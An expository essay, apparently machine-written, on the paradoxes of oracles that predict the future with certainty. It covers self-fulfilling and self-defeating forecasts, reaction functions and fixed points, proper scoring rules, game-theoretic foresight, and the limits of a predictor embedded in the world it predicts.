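# Oracles that predict the future with certainty: their paradoxes, their place in design reasoning, and what can replace them

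## What an oracle of the future is supposed to do

An oracle is a source that only answers questions. An oracle of the future answers questions about events that have not happened yet, and philosophers usually imagine one that is never wrong. Such a certain oracle answers yes or no, without giving a probability. If someone asks it whether a bank will fail on Friday and it says yes, the bank will fail that day.

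Nobody has an oracle that predicts the future with certainty, but people imagine one so that they can remove ignorance from a problem and ask what certain knowledge of the future would mean for free will or rational choice. The idea also appears in engineering. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, discuss proposals for "oracle AI", a system that would forecast events without pursuing goals of its own and might therefore be safer than a system that acts. But someone may hear the oracle's answer and act on it, so the oracle has to be right about a future that includes its own answer.

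### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the best-known ancestor of the certain oracle in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), he asked readers to imagine an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at a single instant, and that can do all the calculations. One formula would then cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes".

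Laplace thought astronomy gave a faint idea of such a mind. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how far Jupiter and Saturn would pull it off course, and calculated that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759. The comet came back, and Laplace considered the calculation a success. He believed that a molecule of air follows a path just as regular as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different.

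This picture conflates determinism with predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism, roughly, as the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes the way things go from then on. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the same thesis as a function that takes the state of the universe at a starting time and, according to the laws, returns exactly one state for any later time. Determinism in this sense doesn't involve a forecaster, whereas predictability requires one that can learn the starting state and finish the calculation before the event happens.

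A world can be deterministic and still be unpredictable to everyone who lives in it. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow into large ones. If an error doubles every day, measuring ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by a little over three days, and no finite accuracy extends it to the whole future. Some things can also be predicted without determinism. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nothing settles in advance when a given radioactive atom will decay, yet physicists can say very precisely how long a lump of the material will take to lose half its atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for humans and other finite predictors, determinism and predictability have no logical connection.

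A fatalist holds that certain events will happen whatever anyone does, whereas a determinist can say that they will happen partly because of what people do.

### Who hears the prediction

Laplace never describes his intelligence as telling anyone what it knows. Arguments about oracles go wrong when they assume such an intelligence but overlook that it doesn't communicate its predictions. It helps to distinguish three arrangements.

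Rummens and Cuypers argue that, if determinism is true, a predictor who stands outside the world, sees all of it and tells nobody in it anything can predict its future. Her prediction is not part of the physical universe, so it cannot disturb anything there. Someone who watches a recording of last night's football match after reading the match report is in roughly this position. She can call every goal before it comes, and no player will hear her. Astronomers get close to the same position from inside the world. Calculating Jupiter's orbit has a minute gravitational effect on Jupiter, but the effect is too small to need allowing for. They can even publish the result, because no reader can change the orbit in response.

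A sealed prediction is one that somebody fixes before the event and keeps from the person it concerns, though other people may act on it. For example, a waiter predicts that a regular customer will order the fish, so he chills a bottle of white wine before she arrives. His prediction doesn't affect her order, because she chooses from the same menu, knowing the same things, as she would have if he had predicted steak. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a superb predictor has already set out the prizes before you choose, also involves a sealed prediction.

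An announced prediction reaches people or machines that can change the outcome. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which the answer is a cause of the event it describes. For example, a radio station warns at seven that the ring road will be jammed by eight, enough drivers take another route, and the road is clear at eight. Traffic is one of the opening examples in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. "Performative prediction" is the machine-learning term for prediction that changes what it predicts.

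A prediction can be kept from the person it concerns and still not be sealed. In an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968, every child in an elementary school took an intelligence test that the teachers believed could identify pupils about to "bloom". The experimenters then picked about 20 percent of the children at random and told the teachers that these were the pupils expected to bloom. Eight months later, those children had gained more IQ points than the rest. The proposed explanation is that the teachers treated them differently. The predictions count as announced because they reached the teachers, who were in a position to change the result.

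*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, which uses the school as its main example, breaks the process into three steps. Someone has to treat the prediction as credible, someone has to use it, if only by forming an expectation, and the thing predicted has to be sensitive to that use. "Without employment, a prediction is inert." Credibility need not come from evidence. People also rely on predictions because the predictor has a reputation, because others rely on them, because office procedure requires it or because the prediction is agreeable, so a fraud with a good reputation can influence events as effectively as a true oracle could.

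Whether an oracle's answer can change an event also depends on how the question defines that event. Suppose a computer system forecasts a high crime rate in a district and the police send extra patrols there. More officers record more crime, even if the amount of crime stays the same, so a forecast of recorded crime helps make itself true. A forecast of crimes committed may have no effect on that number, or may lower it and so make itself less accurate.

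### The reaction function

If a forecaster announces that an event has probability *p*, the true chance of the event once people have heard the forecast is *g*(*p*), where *g* is called the reaction function. For the return of Halley's comet, *g* is flat because the announcement doesn't affect the comet. For the traffic jam, *g* slopes downward because more drivers avoid the road when the announced probability is higher, and for a panic it slopes upward because a higher announced probability makes the panic more likely.

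Oesterheld and colleagues give a worked case of a panic. A newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank, and readers use that figure in deciding whether to take their money out. The authors suppose that the reaction function is

*g*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Putting in some values gives the following.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement |
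|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

If the newspaper prints 10%, 60% or 90%, the figure is still right after everyone has read it, but if it prints 30%, readers' reactions make the figure wrong. A forecast that stays right after it is published satisfies *g*(*p*) = *p*. Such a forecast is self-consistent, and mathematicians call its value a fixed point of *g*. Boeken and colleagues use the same condition to define a correct forecast when forecasts have effects.

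An oracle that predicts with certainty can announce only a 0% or 100% chance of a run, and at this bank neither is self-consistent. If it predicts a run, there is a 5.4% chance that none comes; if it predicts calm, there is an 8.1% chance of a run. If those chances are real, rather than a result of the forecaster's ignorance about the depositors, nothing can guarantee a correct yes or no, although three different percentages would be exactly right.

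A self-consistent forecast is not necessarily self-fulfilling. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse is self-consistent because announcing it has no effect on the eclipse, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast is made true by its announcement. Suppose the chance of a bank run would have been 10% if the newspaper had printed no forecast. A printed forecast of 90% is then self-fulfilling if it was false when the editor wrote it but became true because of how readers reacted. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for beliefs that start out false and come true through the behaviour they provoke. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he illustrated the idea with a parable about a bank run, though his main concern was racial discrimination. Karl Popper later named the phenomenon the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose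 family brought a prophecy about by trying to escape it.

A self-defeating forecast is one that the announcement makes false. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing or start vaccinating, so that many of the cases never occur. The public may then conclude that the forecasters were incompetent, even though the forecast helped prevent those cases. Boeken and colleagues' formal definition is wider and covers any forecast that differs from the chances it produces. That would include ordinary mistakes, so the narrower sense is more useful. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes the purest case, a counterpredictive device that does the opposite of whatever anyone tells it that it will do.

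### Grading a forecast that comes as a percentage

Real forecasters usually cannot answer yes or no, so they give probabilities. Laplace treated probability as a measure of partial knowledge. In his example, one of three urns is full of black balls, the other two are full of white balls, and a ball is drawn from the third urn. For someone who doesn't know which urn is which, the probability of drawing black is one third. It rises to one half if they learn that the first urn holds white balls, and to one if they learn that the second does too, even though the contents of the urns haven't changed. The intelligence Laplace imagined, which knows everything from the start, would never need a probability between zero and one.

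We need a long record of forecasts to tell a good percentage from a bad one, because one dry day cannot refute a 70% forecast of rain. A forecaster has good calibration if events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, events forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) applies this check to 85 rain forecasts. The forecasters were far too confident when they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, since it rained only half the time in those cases.

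Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a single score that would reward forecasters for telling rainy days from dry ones. He also wanted a score that they could not game, because he had seen badly designed scores tempt forecasters to aim for a good score instead of trying to predict the weather.

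The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. An oracle that predicted the future with certainty would always score 0. (Brier's own version added the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score.) In Brier's ten-day example, with rain on three days, a constant forecast of 30% averages 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts averaged 0.095 because they distinguished the rainy days from the dry ones.

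What makes the score hard to game is a bit of algebra. Suppose the true chance is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. The expected cost is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot control the last term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The squared gap between *p* and *q* is smallest when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for hedging at 50%, and 0.30 for claiming the event is certain. A scoring rule is proper if no report does better on average than the honest one, and strictly proper, as Brier's is, if every other report does worse.

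All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, and most later work on scoring makes it without stating it. When a prediction is announced, *q* is no longer a fixed number but a function of the report, *g*(*p*). The last term in the formula then also changes with the report, and a forecaster might lower the expected penalty by misstating the probability to make the event easier to predict.

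### What to ask before assuming an oracle

Anyone who assumes an oracle in an argument or a design has to answer three questions. The first is whether there is a true answer that stays true after it reaches the people who can act on it. The second is whether anything inside the same world as the event could give that answer in time. The third is whether the answer would help whoever receives it, or would leave them with nothing to decide or worse off than if they had heard nothing. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. For example, the newspaper's 90% is a true answer that a clever enough analyst could work out, but printing it would probably make the bank fail.

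## Checking whether an announced forecast can come true

You can test whether an announced forecast can be right by writing down the reaction function *g* and finding every value of *p* at which *g*(*p*) = *p*. If there are none, even a perfect forecaster can't announce a true forecast. If there are several, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to announce.

### The test on a bridge

Suppose a radio station announces every morning the probability *p* that a certain bridge will jam. The higher the figure, the more drivers go another way, and the true chance of a jam becomes

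*g*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*.

If the station relies on an oracle that predicts with certainty, it can announce only a yes or a no. A yes amounts to announcing *p* = 1, which keeps enough drivers away that the chance of a jam falls to 0.3, so the oracle is wrong on seven mornings in ten. A no amounts to announcing *p* = 0, which leaves the chance at 0.9, so the oracle is wrong on nine mornings in ten. Knowing more about the drivers wouldn't help, because neither answer reliably comes true once announced.

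A forecast given as a percentage can come true. Setting *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p* gives 1.6*p* = 0.9, so *p* = 0.5625. If the station announces 56.25%, the bridge jams on 56.25% of such mornings. The equation has no other solution, so this is the only self-consistent forecast.

A forecaster who knows *g* but can't solve the equation can find the answer by trial and error on paper. Announcing 50% would produce a true chance of 60%, so the answer is above 50%. Announcing 75% would produce 45%, so the answer is below 75%. Announcing the midpoint, 62.5%, would produce 52.5%, so the answer is between 50% and 62.5%. The next midpoint to try is 56.25%.

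Now suppose that most drivers use the same navigation app, which diverts them as soon as the announced chance of a jam reaches 50%. The true chance is 90% if the announced chance is below 50%, and 10% otherwise. Every forecast below 50% is then too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no forecast can be accurate, even one given as a percentage.

In practice the hard part is writing down *g*, and even the direction of its slope can be surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a weatherman who warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people along the shore. The warning draws sightseers who want to watch the wave, and some of them drown. Someone who assumed that warnings save lives would have expected *g* to slope down, but here the warning adds deaths.

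An announcement can change the outcome without anyone believing it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in a field's open journals and publishes the prediction in one of them, which adds one to the total. Harel sets such cases aside because his subject is how agents respond to what they believe. But a forecaster checking whether the prediction can come true still has to count the extra paper.

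### When the only answers are yes and no

The test is simplest when the oracle's answer completely settles whether the event happens. There are then four possibilities.

| After a "yes" | After a "no" | Answers that stay true |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | The event happens | Yes |
| It doesn't happen | It doesn't happen | No |
| The event happens | It doesn't happen | Both |
| It doesn't happen | The event happens | Neither |

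Comets and eclipses belong in the first two rows. The counterpredictive device belongs in the last.

Merton's bank run is a case where either forecast would come true once announced. In his 1948 parable, the Last National Bank is sound until depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which ruins it. If the depositors had trusted an oracle instead of a rumour, the oracle would have been right whether it predicted ruin or calm. We therefore couldn't infer from its perfect record whether the bank was sound. Which forecast an oracle would choose in such a case is a separate and troubling question.

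A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggested that "self-fulfilling prophecy" should perhaps require at least two fixed points. That definition fits Merton's bank, but I think the bridge example shows it is too strict.

If the bridge would have jammed on 90% of mornings without a forecast, then a forecast of 56.25% becomes true only when the station announces it, even though it is the only fixed point.

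Popper's term "Oedipus effect" covers any influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether it helps cause the event or prevent it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he imagined a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Everyone in the market would sell on the third day, so prices would fall a day early and the forecast would be false.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the case against foresight

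According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can negate itself. In 1935 he criticized other economists for often assuming that everyone in a market has perfect foresight. Glasner (2017), in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*, quotes this criticism at length. Morgenstern complained that the theory needed "demi-gods" in place of ordinary people, and argued that unlimited foresight contradicts itself.

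Morgenstern took his example from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes flees London on the Dover train with Professor Moriarty after him. He expects Moriarty to overtake him on a faster special train, so he gets off at a station on the way. A cleverer Moriarty would foresee this and stop at the same station. Holmes would foresee that and stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision, never knowledge, could end this chain of reasoning.

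Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann gave a better answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They assigned a number to what each outcome is worth to Moriarty, and assumed that Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains.

| | Holmes gets off at Canterbury | Holmes goes on to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | 100 | −50 |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 0 | 100 |

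Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes, loses 50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes to the Continent, and scores 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, since the chase then continues. In the solution, both men randomise. Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 60% and otherwise goes on to Dover, while Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60% and otherwise to Canterbury.

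Announcing these odds gives neither man a reason to change his plan. If Moriarty learns that Holmes has a 40% chance of going to Dover, his average payoff is 0.4 × 100 = 40 for going to Dover and 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 for going to Canterbury. Holmes likewise loses 40 on average at either station. They end up in the same place 48% of the time.

An announced forecast that Holmes has a 41% chance of going to Dover would not be stable. Moriarty would do better by always going to Dover, and if Holmes expected this, he would always get off at Canterbury. If the forecast were 39%, Moriarty would always go to Canterbury and Holmes to Dover. As with the navigation app, behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other, and randomising makes a stable forecast possible in between. But randomising doesn't solve the problem for an oracle that predicts with certainty. If the oracle told both men which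 station Holmes's coin toss would select, and they could still change their plans, they would start trying to outguess each other again.

Friedrich Hayek had answered Morgenstern's broader attack in 1937. As Glasner tells it, Morgenstern thought correct foresight was an assumption meant to bring about equilibrium, while Hayek thought it was part of the definition of equilibrium, a state in which people's expectations come true when they act on them. If no such state exists, nobody can have correct foresight, and Glasner thinks this is the case in a single chase where neither man can randomise.

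### Proving that a true forecast exists

In 1954 two papers argued that Morgenstern was too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, dealt with economic and other social forecasts. Herbert Simon dealt with elections, where voters who hear a forecast may move towards the leading candidate or the trailing one. Both relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

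In the proof for a single probability, let *d*(*p*) = *g*(*p*) − *p*, the amount by which the true chance exceeds the announced one.

- At *p* = 0, *d* is zero or positive, because no chance is below 0.
- At *p* = 1, *d* is zero or negative, because no chance is above 1.
- If *g* has no jumps, *d* has none either, so it must equal zero somewhere on the way from one end to the other. At that point *g*(*p*) = *p*.

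On a graph, an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to cross the diagonal. The proof doesn't apply to the drivers with the navigation app because their curve jumps across the diagonal. When the forecast is just below 50%, the true chance is about 40 points higher than the forecast, and when the forecast is 50%, the true chance is 40 points lower.

Brouwer's theorem extends this to several forecasts at once. Suppose the station also announces the chance that a nearby tunnel will jam, and drivers who avoid one route crowd into the other. Each pair of announced chances is a point in a square, and the pair that results from drivers' reactions is also a point in that square. By the theorem, if small changes in the announcement never cause sudden jumps in the result, at least one announced pair matches the pair it produces. The station can announce that pair and be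 right about both routes.

None of this helps an oracle that must answer yes or no, because the theorem guarantees a fixed point somewhere from 0 to 1 but doesn't guarantee that it is at 0 or 1.

### Why repeated correction is not the same thing

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck illustrated the problem with an example that Harel calls a classic. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. The economist could allow for this reaction and publish a corrected forecast, but growers would react to that one too.

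Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that Buck had misread their theorem. They said he had made the tempting mistake of thinking it depended on the corrections converging, so that the forecast would eventually match the growers' response.

Repeatedly replacing a forecast with the true chance it produces can lead to a correct forecast, but it can also miss one that exists. In the bridge example, starting at 90% gives forecasts of 90%, 36%, 68.4%, 49%, 60.6% and 53.6%, which close in on the correct forecast of 56.25%. But suppose drivers react very strongly to changes in the forecast between 40% and 60% and hardly at all outside that range. The true chance is 90% for any forecast up to 40%, falls in a straight line to 10% at a forecast of 60%, and stays there for higher forecasts. A forecast of 50% is then exactly right, but a forecaster who starts at 51% will announce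 46%, then 66%, and then alternate between 10% and 90% forever.

The trial-and-error search on paper would find a correct forecast immediately, but only if the forecaster already knows *g*. Perdomo points out that the 1954 papers proved a correct forecast exists but did not show how to find one efficiently, and researchers took up the problem of learning a calibrated forecast when nobody knows *g* much later.

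### The objection to continuity

In the early 1980s, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon should not have used continuous variables in his proof, and that mathematics alone cannot establish a fact about voters. He also thought the proof was unnecessary because everyone already knew of published election forecasts that had come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* also argues that Simon misapplied Brouwer's theorem, and that the real burden of his proof is sociological. *In short*, Barrow's 1998 letter defending his book *Impossibility*, insists that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

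The first of two worries is that votes and choices come in whole units. This rules out an oracle restricted to yes or no, as the table of four possibilities shows, but it matters much less when the units are small. If the radio station can announce only whole percentages, no forecast for the bridge is exactly right, but announcing 56% produces a true chance of 56.4%, and that error is too small to matter to anyone planning a journey.

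The other worry is that some audiences' reactions may jump, which using finer units doesn't prevent. Each driver either takes the bridge or doesn't, but if thousands of drivers decide to avoid it at different forecast figures, the chance of a jam falls gradually as the forecast rises. If one app decides for all of them, the chance drops suddenly at a single figure. So Aubert was right that the proof needs a factual premise, namely that reactions don't jump, though this will often be close to true for a large and varied crowd. Perdomo shows that a forecaster who may randomise can match outcomes on average even when reactions jump, but this is a weaker result than making a single correct forecast.

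### How voters react to published forecasts

Researchers have since tried to measure such reactions in elections. *g* slopes upwards if a good forecast wins a candidate votes (a bandwagon effect) and downwards if it sends sympathy votes to her rival (an underdog effect). The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, but found no underdog effect. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note that published findings on the strength of the two effects conflict. They trace the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness, so both could occur in the same electorate.

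A forecast can also persuade people not to vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race. Some saw the candidate's projected share of the vote, some saw her probability of winning, and some saw both. A projected share of 55% and an 87% chance of winning described the same polling data. On average, people who saw the 55% expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, and those who saw the 87% expected 64.6%. Some had apparently confused the two kinds of number. Voters react to what they think a forecast means, so the reaction function can change with how a newspaper presents the same information.

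The second experiment was a game with real money. The researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a forecast that supposedly came from a poll, but the researchers had drawn the numbers at random. A forecast win probability 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9.

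The way voting fell is relevant to Aubert's objection. The players did not vote as if they were maximising their winnings. A decisive vote was worth $4 to a player, so that would have meant paying the $1 only when the chance of casting one was above a quarter, and voting would have dropped sharply outside a narrow band around even odds. Telling players that their group was larger or smaller also made no difference, and Westwood and colleagues conclude that people rely on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter. A rough sense that varies from person to person would tend to make a reaction function smooth.

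Westwood and colleagues detected no effect from the projected vote share in this game, and argue that probabilities do more to discourage voting. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because the estimated coefficients were similar, at −0.13 for vote share and −0.17 for win probability. The experiment could measure the effect of vote share much less precisely because the shares ranged only from 40% to 60%.

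Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. Suppose 510 of 1,000 eligible voters prefer the leader, 490 prefer her rival, and 60% of each group would normally vote. The leader wins by 306 votes to 294. If a confident forecast lowers turnout by 3.4 points among her supporters only, she loses by 289 to 294. If it lowers turnout by the same amount on both sides, she still wins, by 289 to 277. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players in the game reacted differently when the forecast favoured their own team. They based their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 on other evidence, namely that forecasting sites had left-leaning audiences and that probabilities raised people's certainty most when their own candidate was ahead.

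Evidence from real elections on whether forecasts change turnout is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. Those polls were about as close to a certain forecast as voters get, and turnout was 12 percentage points lower under that arrangement. In American field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but sending the same message by postcard had no detectable effect.

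On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Traders could see the same early counts, so the forecast may not have caused all of this movement.

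Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that their game did not measure voting in an actual election. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, they also accept that their work cannot definitively show whether forecasts were decisive in 2016. Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Westwood argue in a paper discussed in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that presidential elections are too rare to show whether the forecasts are any good. Estimating a reaction function from election results would be harder still, because we never see how the same election would have turned out if people had heard different forecasts.

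## Checking whether the oracle could exist inside the world it predicts

An oracle that people could consult would have to be a physical thing in the world it predicts. The paradox of predictability is a puzzle about whether such an oracle could be right about everything.

### The red and green lamps

Ismael sets up the puzzle with a box that has a red lamp and a green lamp. If the box receives the prediction "green", it lights the red lamp, and if it receives "red", it lights the green one. Such a box is easy to build, and nothing in it is random. Suppose an oracle has to press a button marked "red" or "green" at 11:59, and the button sends that prediction to the box, which lights one lamp at noon.

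The paradox comes from five assumptions that all look harmless.

- The world is deterministic, so its state this morning, together with the laws of nature, fixes which lamp will light.
- The oracle knows that state and those laws, and never makes a mistake in its calculations.
- Anyone who knows enough to work out the answer can announce it.
- The oracle presses its button at 11:59, and the signal reaches the box.
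- The box works.

By the first three assumptions, the oracle presses the button that matches the lamp. By the last two, it presses the button that doesn't.

The mistake is to assume that anyone who can work out the answer can announce it. Rummens and Cuypers show this by giving the predictor a default. Suppose the oracle presses "green" whenever it finds no answer that would stay true. At 11:59 it presses "green", and at noon the red lamp lights. Anyone who knows about the default, including the oracle, can work this out beforehand. The oracle knows that the red lamp will light, but it can't press "red", because then the green lamp would light. It could still privately tell a friend "red", as long as the friend doesn't touch the box.

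The silent observer outside the world doesn't have this problem, because she can make her prediction match the lamp without affecting it. Rummens and Cuypers call this external predictability, and call prediction by a part of the world embedded predictability. The oracle's prediction is the button press, which the laws have already fixed along with the lamp. Requiring the two to match is an extra condition that the world may not satisfy.

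Sometimes the world does satisfy this condition. In 1968 the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a man who finds a "book of life" that describes everything he has done and will do, and who reads it without making any of it false. Every entry would have to stay true after he read it. It is easy to imagine this for an entry saying he will go to a concert, if he likes the idea. But if he owns Ismael's box and copies the book's entry about the lamps into it, no entry naming a colour can be true. Rummens and Cuypers accept that a world could contain such a book, but consider it a quirk because so many unrelated facts would have to coincide.

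The brain scientist Donald MacKay asked whether a person would have to believe a prediction of their own choice. Suppose brains work like clockwork, and scientists who have secretly examined yours work out that you will order tea. If they tell you and you believe them, your brain is no longer in the state they examined. They could allow for this and write a prediction that would come true if you believed it. But its truth would then depend on your believing it, so you wouldn't be making a mistake if you rejected it. MacKay concluded that your choice is undetermined from your own point of view, even if onlookers can predict it. His argument works for a complete description of your brain, which has to change when you learn something, but not for every choice. If you would order tea whatever anyone told you, the scientists can tell you so, and you would be wrong to doubt them.

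### A subject who works out the prediction alone

Keeping a prediction secret may not protect it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) pointed out that people can often tell what someone expects of them. If an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record, the driver can tell that the agent expects another crash, and may drive more carefully. Scriven also considered a person who knows everything the predictor knows about him and can do the same calculations. Scriven called this person contrapredictive if proving the predictor wrong matters more to him than anything he could gain from the choice itself.

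Scriven's proof begins with the assumption that the predictor's information implies that the subject will choose red. The subject has the same information, so he works out the prediction and chooses green. The information therefore implied something false, which it couldn't have done if it were all true. So true information can't imply any particular choice. Tossing a coin would be a less reliable way for the subject to avoid being predicted, because the predictor would still guess right half the time.

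Scriven accepted that the proof works only if the subject has more options than predictors to defy. If his only options are red and green, and one person predicts red and another predicts green, one of them will be right. A lucky guess doesn't count against the proof, because Scriven was concerned only with predictions that the predictor has good reason to trust.

In 1966, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the proof depends on a hidden premise, that both sides can do enough calculation to finish. But the predictor has to allow for everything the subject will calculate, and the subject has to repeat everything the predictor calculated. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other has. Then no pair of times lets them both finish. If the predictor has six hours and the subject has five, the predictor will finish and be right,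 because the subject runs out of time before he learns which prediction to defy. If the subject has seven hours instead, he will finish, but the predictor won't and can only guess.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a subject too quick for it, and that for any subject there could be a predictor quick enough. Scriven needed the stronger claim that there could be a single subject whom no possible predictor could predict. He could get this by giving the subject unlimited time, but then the predictor could have unlimited time too, and each might go on calculating forever.

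This reply seems right for sealed predictions. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) similarly concludes that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict what he will do, provided she doesn't tell him. But more computing power doesn't help against Ismael's box, which does no calculating. It only waits for the button, so it will act after the oracle however long the oracle takes.

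### A program that consults its own predictor

The same trick works inside a computer, where a program can obtain the prediction itself. Suppose a predictor takes the text of any program and outputs 0 or 1 as its prediction of the digit the program will print. A program can make the prediction wrong by doing three things.

1. It gives the predictor a copy of its own text.
2. It waits for the answer.
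3. It prints the other digit.

The program prints 1 if the predictor answers 0, and 0 if it answers 1. If the predictor never answers, the program never prints anything, and the predictor has failed to make a prediction. The first step is possible because a program can generate its own text without storing a full copy of it. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that this can always be arranged. Alan Turing used a similar construction in 1936 to prove that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

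*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) adapts the construction to laboratory equipment whose software can analyse an experiment while it runs. The predictor must answer by a deadline. The controller runs the predictor on a description of the current experiment, then adjusts the equipment to produce the opposite of the predicted result.

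In the simplest design by Wani and colleagues, a single photon enters an interferometer, which splits light between two paths and then recombines it. If the prediction is that detector 0 will click, the controller shifts the light on one path by half a wavelength, and the photon goes to detector 1. If the prediction is detector 1, the controller makes no shift, and the photon goes to detector 0. Each result is certain in an ideal interferometer, so quantum randomness doesn't cause the predictor's failure. Wani and colleagues say that an ordinary computer could produce the same failure.

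They propose breaking the route that runs from the experiment's description, through the predictor, to anything that can change the current result. The software may still store and audit the description, or use it to set up later runs. This amounts to sealing the prediction until the event is over, so the equipment can no longer use a forecast of its own behaviour to adjust what it is doing.

Each contrary program defeats the predictor it consults, but another predictor may succeed. If the first predictor takes ten seconds, the program takes slightly longer, because it has to wait for the answer and then reverse it. A predictor with twenty seconds can run the program and see what it prints. Someone could then write a new program that consults the slower predictor, and so on, as in Lewis and Richardson's contest. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* concludes that every universal predictor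 is too slow for some tasks, and in particular for predicting its own actions.

### Whether the paradox refutes determinism

Karl Popper went much further in 1950, arguing that no physical predictor can predict all of its own future states, and that even classical physics is therefore indeterministic. One of his arguments was that once a subject learns about its predictor, the two become a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself. Another used Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. Popper suggested that a computer couldn't predict whether it would later be able to answer such a question about itself. But Rummens and Cuypers point out that one could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever anyone asks it about mathematics, and that message would be easy to predict.

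In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács defends a conclusion close to Popper's. She argues that the paradox removes an obstacle to free will by refuting "scientific determinism", the view that deterministic laws govern everything and that someone could use them to predict any event exactly.

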